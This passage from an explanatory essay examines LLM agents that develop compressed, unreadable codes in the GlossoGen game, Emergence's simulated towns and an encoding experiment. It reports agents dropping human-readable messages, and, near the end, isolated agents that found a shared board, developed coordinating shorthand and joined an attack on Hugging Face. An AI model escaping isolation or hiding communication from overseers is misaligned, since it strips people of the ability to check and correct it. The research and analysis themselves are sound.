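and send n in binary. The values 2, 0 and 5 give 77, or 01001101. At first the pairs did little better than guessing. Some succeeded after Anand and colleagues penalized the sender for using one message for two objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view and trained the sender before the receiver. Results still varied a good deal between runs.

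Unlike the codes inside small networks, these codes are easy for people to inspect, because the rules are written in the prompts in plain English and anyone can use them to decode a message by hand. People can therefore understand a system even when its messages are unreadable on their own, as long as the agents write down their rules and follow them.

### GlossoGen and the sick alien

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for experiments with LLM agents, in which the agents start out in English and nobody tells them to stop using it. The team, which includes the iterated-learning researcher Simon Kirby, built a game around a sick alien called Veyru. Three of the researchers describe the game in a Schmidt Sciences post, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). Veyru is a cube that gives off sounds and colors. A stranger with it can see its symptoms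 but knows nothing about its anatomy. A doctor knows how to treat it but can only talk to the stranger from a distance. The longer they take to communicate, the sicker Veyru gets.

The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an instruction that began as a full English sentence and shrank over several rounds to five characters, "@D8fB", which the other agent still understood and acted on. The agents had no need to hide anything. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the resulting languages were compositional and could form new words from existing parts, but that people could not understand them.

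Agents developed such languages only when they ran on the strongest available models, were under pressure to be brief, and had a "postmortem" after each round in which they could discuss what had gone wrong and agree on conventions. Pressure to be brief had also mattered in the earlier experiments, where a penalty on length led small networks to shorten frequent messages.

Newcomers could learn a finished language just by seeing it in use, and they took an active part in learning it. Weaker models that could not have invented a language could still learn one. This fits the earlier finding that new receivers pick up structured codes more easily. If an unreadable shorthand spreads more easily than it starts, a few strong models could introduce it to a much larger group. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also see in their results the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation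 builds on what the last one achieved. Researchers had previously found such evolution only in people.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the results as new languages, but a string such as "@D8fB" could also be English in an encoded form. Its short length doesn't rule this out, because five characters drawn from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard allow about 7.7 billion combinations, more than enough to number every instruction the doctor might want to give. If "@D" stood for one English phrase and "8fB" for another, someone with the right list could turn the message back into the original sentence, and the grammar and meanings would still be English. The case for a new language would be stronger if the parts combined by rules that English lacks, or expressed distinctions that take a long explanation in English.

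Either way, a person reading the transcript can't follow it. Baroni wanted machines to have a human-like code partly so that people could check what the machines were telling each other. The agents in this experiment started with such a code but gave it up because they needed to communicate quickly. Schmidt Sciences adds that a person could no longer step in for one of the agents, which matters for any system where people and machines are meant to share the work.

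### Shorthand in simulated towns

Reports of similar behavior have come from simulations not designed as language experiments. Emergence, an AI company in New York, runs a virtual world in which LLM agents hold jobs, earn money, vote and build reputations. According to SmarterArticles, the language findings come from the company's second run, which had 80 agents in eight towns and lasted 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth used a mix of them.

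The agents coined many expressions. In the town run on Mistral's model, the phrase "the ledger remembers" came up more than 5,000 times. It meant that the records would show what an agent had done. Claude agents used "name-first" for taking personal responsibility for a claim. In the mixed town, a "cold read" was a check by someone with no stake in the result. One Claude agent described a document that had passed three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time".

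*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) and *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (Euronews, 2026) both reported that people could not understand up to half the messages. According to SmarterArticles, the unreadable share in the first days was about 55 percent for Gemini agents, 50 percent for OpenAI's, over 40 percent for Claude and 20 percent for DeepSeek, while Qwen and Mistral agents stayed mostly readable.

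The headlines repeat the mistake of 2017. Nothing in these examples suggests that the agents were trying to exclude anyone, and the sentences have ordinary English grammar. The sentence about the paper makes reasonable sense to a reader who knows what a "cold read" is. SmarterArticles calls this compression rather than a cipher, which seems right, although some of the wording is also ornate. It is closer to professional jargon than to a new language, and much closer to English than "@D8fB" is.

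The percentages are hard to interpret. Each single-model town ran only once in this season, so a difference between Gemini and Mistral agents could reflect the models or the way one town happened to develop. There is no figure, for comparison, for how much an outsider would understand of the messages in a hospital or a software company. As of September 2026, Emergence had not released the transcripts, so other researchers could not check its counts. GlossoGen is better evidence about causes because the researchers could change one condition at a time and repeat the game, but the simulated towns better show that shorthand can arise in long, varied work where no experimenter has set up a reason for it.

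*AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) summarizes a report from Northeastern University in which linguists studied the agents' conversations in the towns and found less slang where different models took part. This finding deserves a controlled test. Copies of one model may share so many associations that they can interpret an odd metaphor without explanation, while a different model could not. If so, mixing models might be a simple way to keep agents' language readable. But the protection would have limits, because GlossoGen's weaker models learned a shorthand from stronger ones, and two different models agreed on a code in Anand and colleagues' game.

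Agents have also developed shorthand outside simulated towns. During a security evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a message board they could share. Anand and colleagues report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and that about 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Schmidt Sciences says that the agents developed shorthand for coordinating and passing on what they had learned. The case matters more for security than for linguistics, but it shows that agents can develop conventions on a channel they were not meant to have.

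### What the models already know

None of these experiments can show that linguistic structure arises from nothing, because the models were trained on human text that contains or describes nearly every kind of structure they might produce. That text is full of compound words, abbreviations, part numbers and explanations of how to build a code. To reach the base-six solution, for example, a pair of LLMs only has to apply a method from arithmetic textbooks to the letters it is given, whereas a pair of untrained networks would have to invent something like place-value notation.

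The postmortem in GlossoGen shows even more clearly what the agents start with. They can negotiate their first convention because they already share English, whereas the people in Lewis's puzzle had no language to negotiate in. Without that discussion, the new language did not appear. The experiment therefore studies how speakers of one language make another, as people do when they design a shorthand or a set of signals. The original simulations set out to explain an earlier step, which is how conventions arise among agents that have no language yet.

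Comparisons between conditions are still informative. If the same model develops a compositional code with a debriefing but not without one, the debriefing made the difference, regardless of what the model had read. Such experiments can identify what leads agents to use structure they already know or to abandon words that people understand. They can't show where that structure came from, because studying that requires agents that start without a language.
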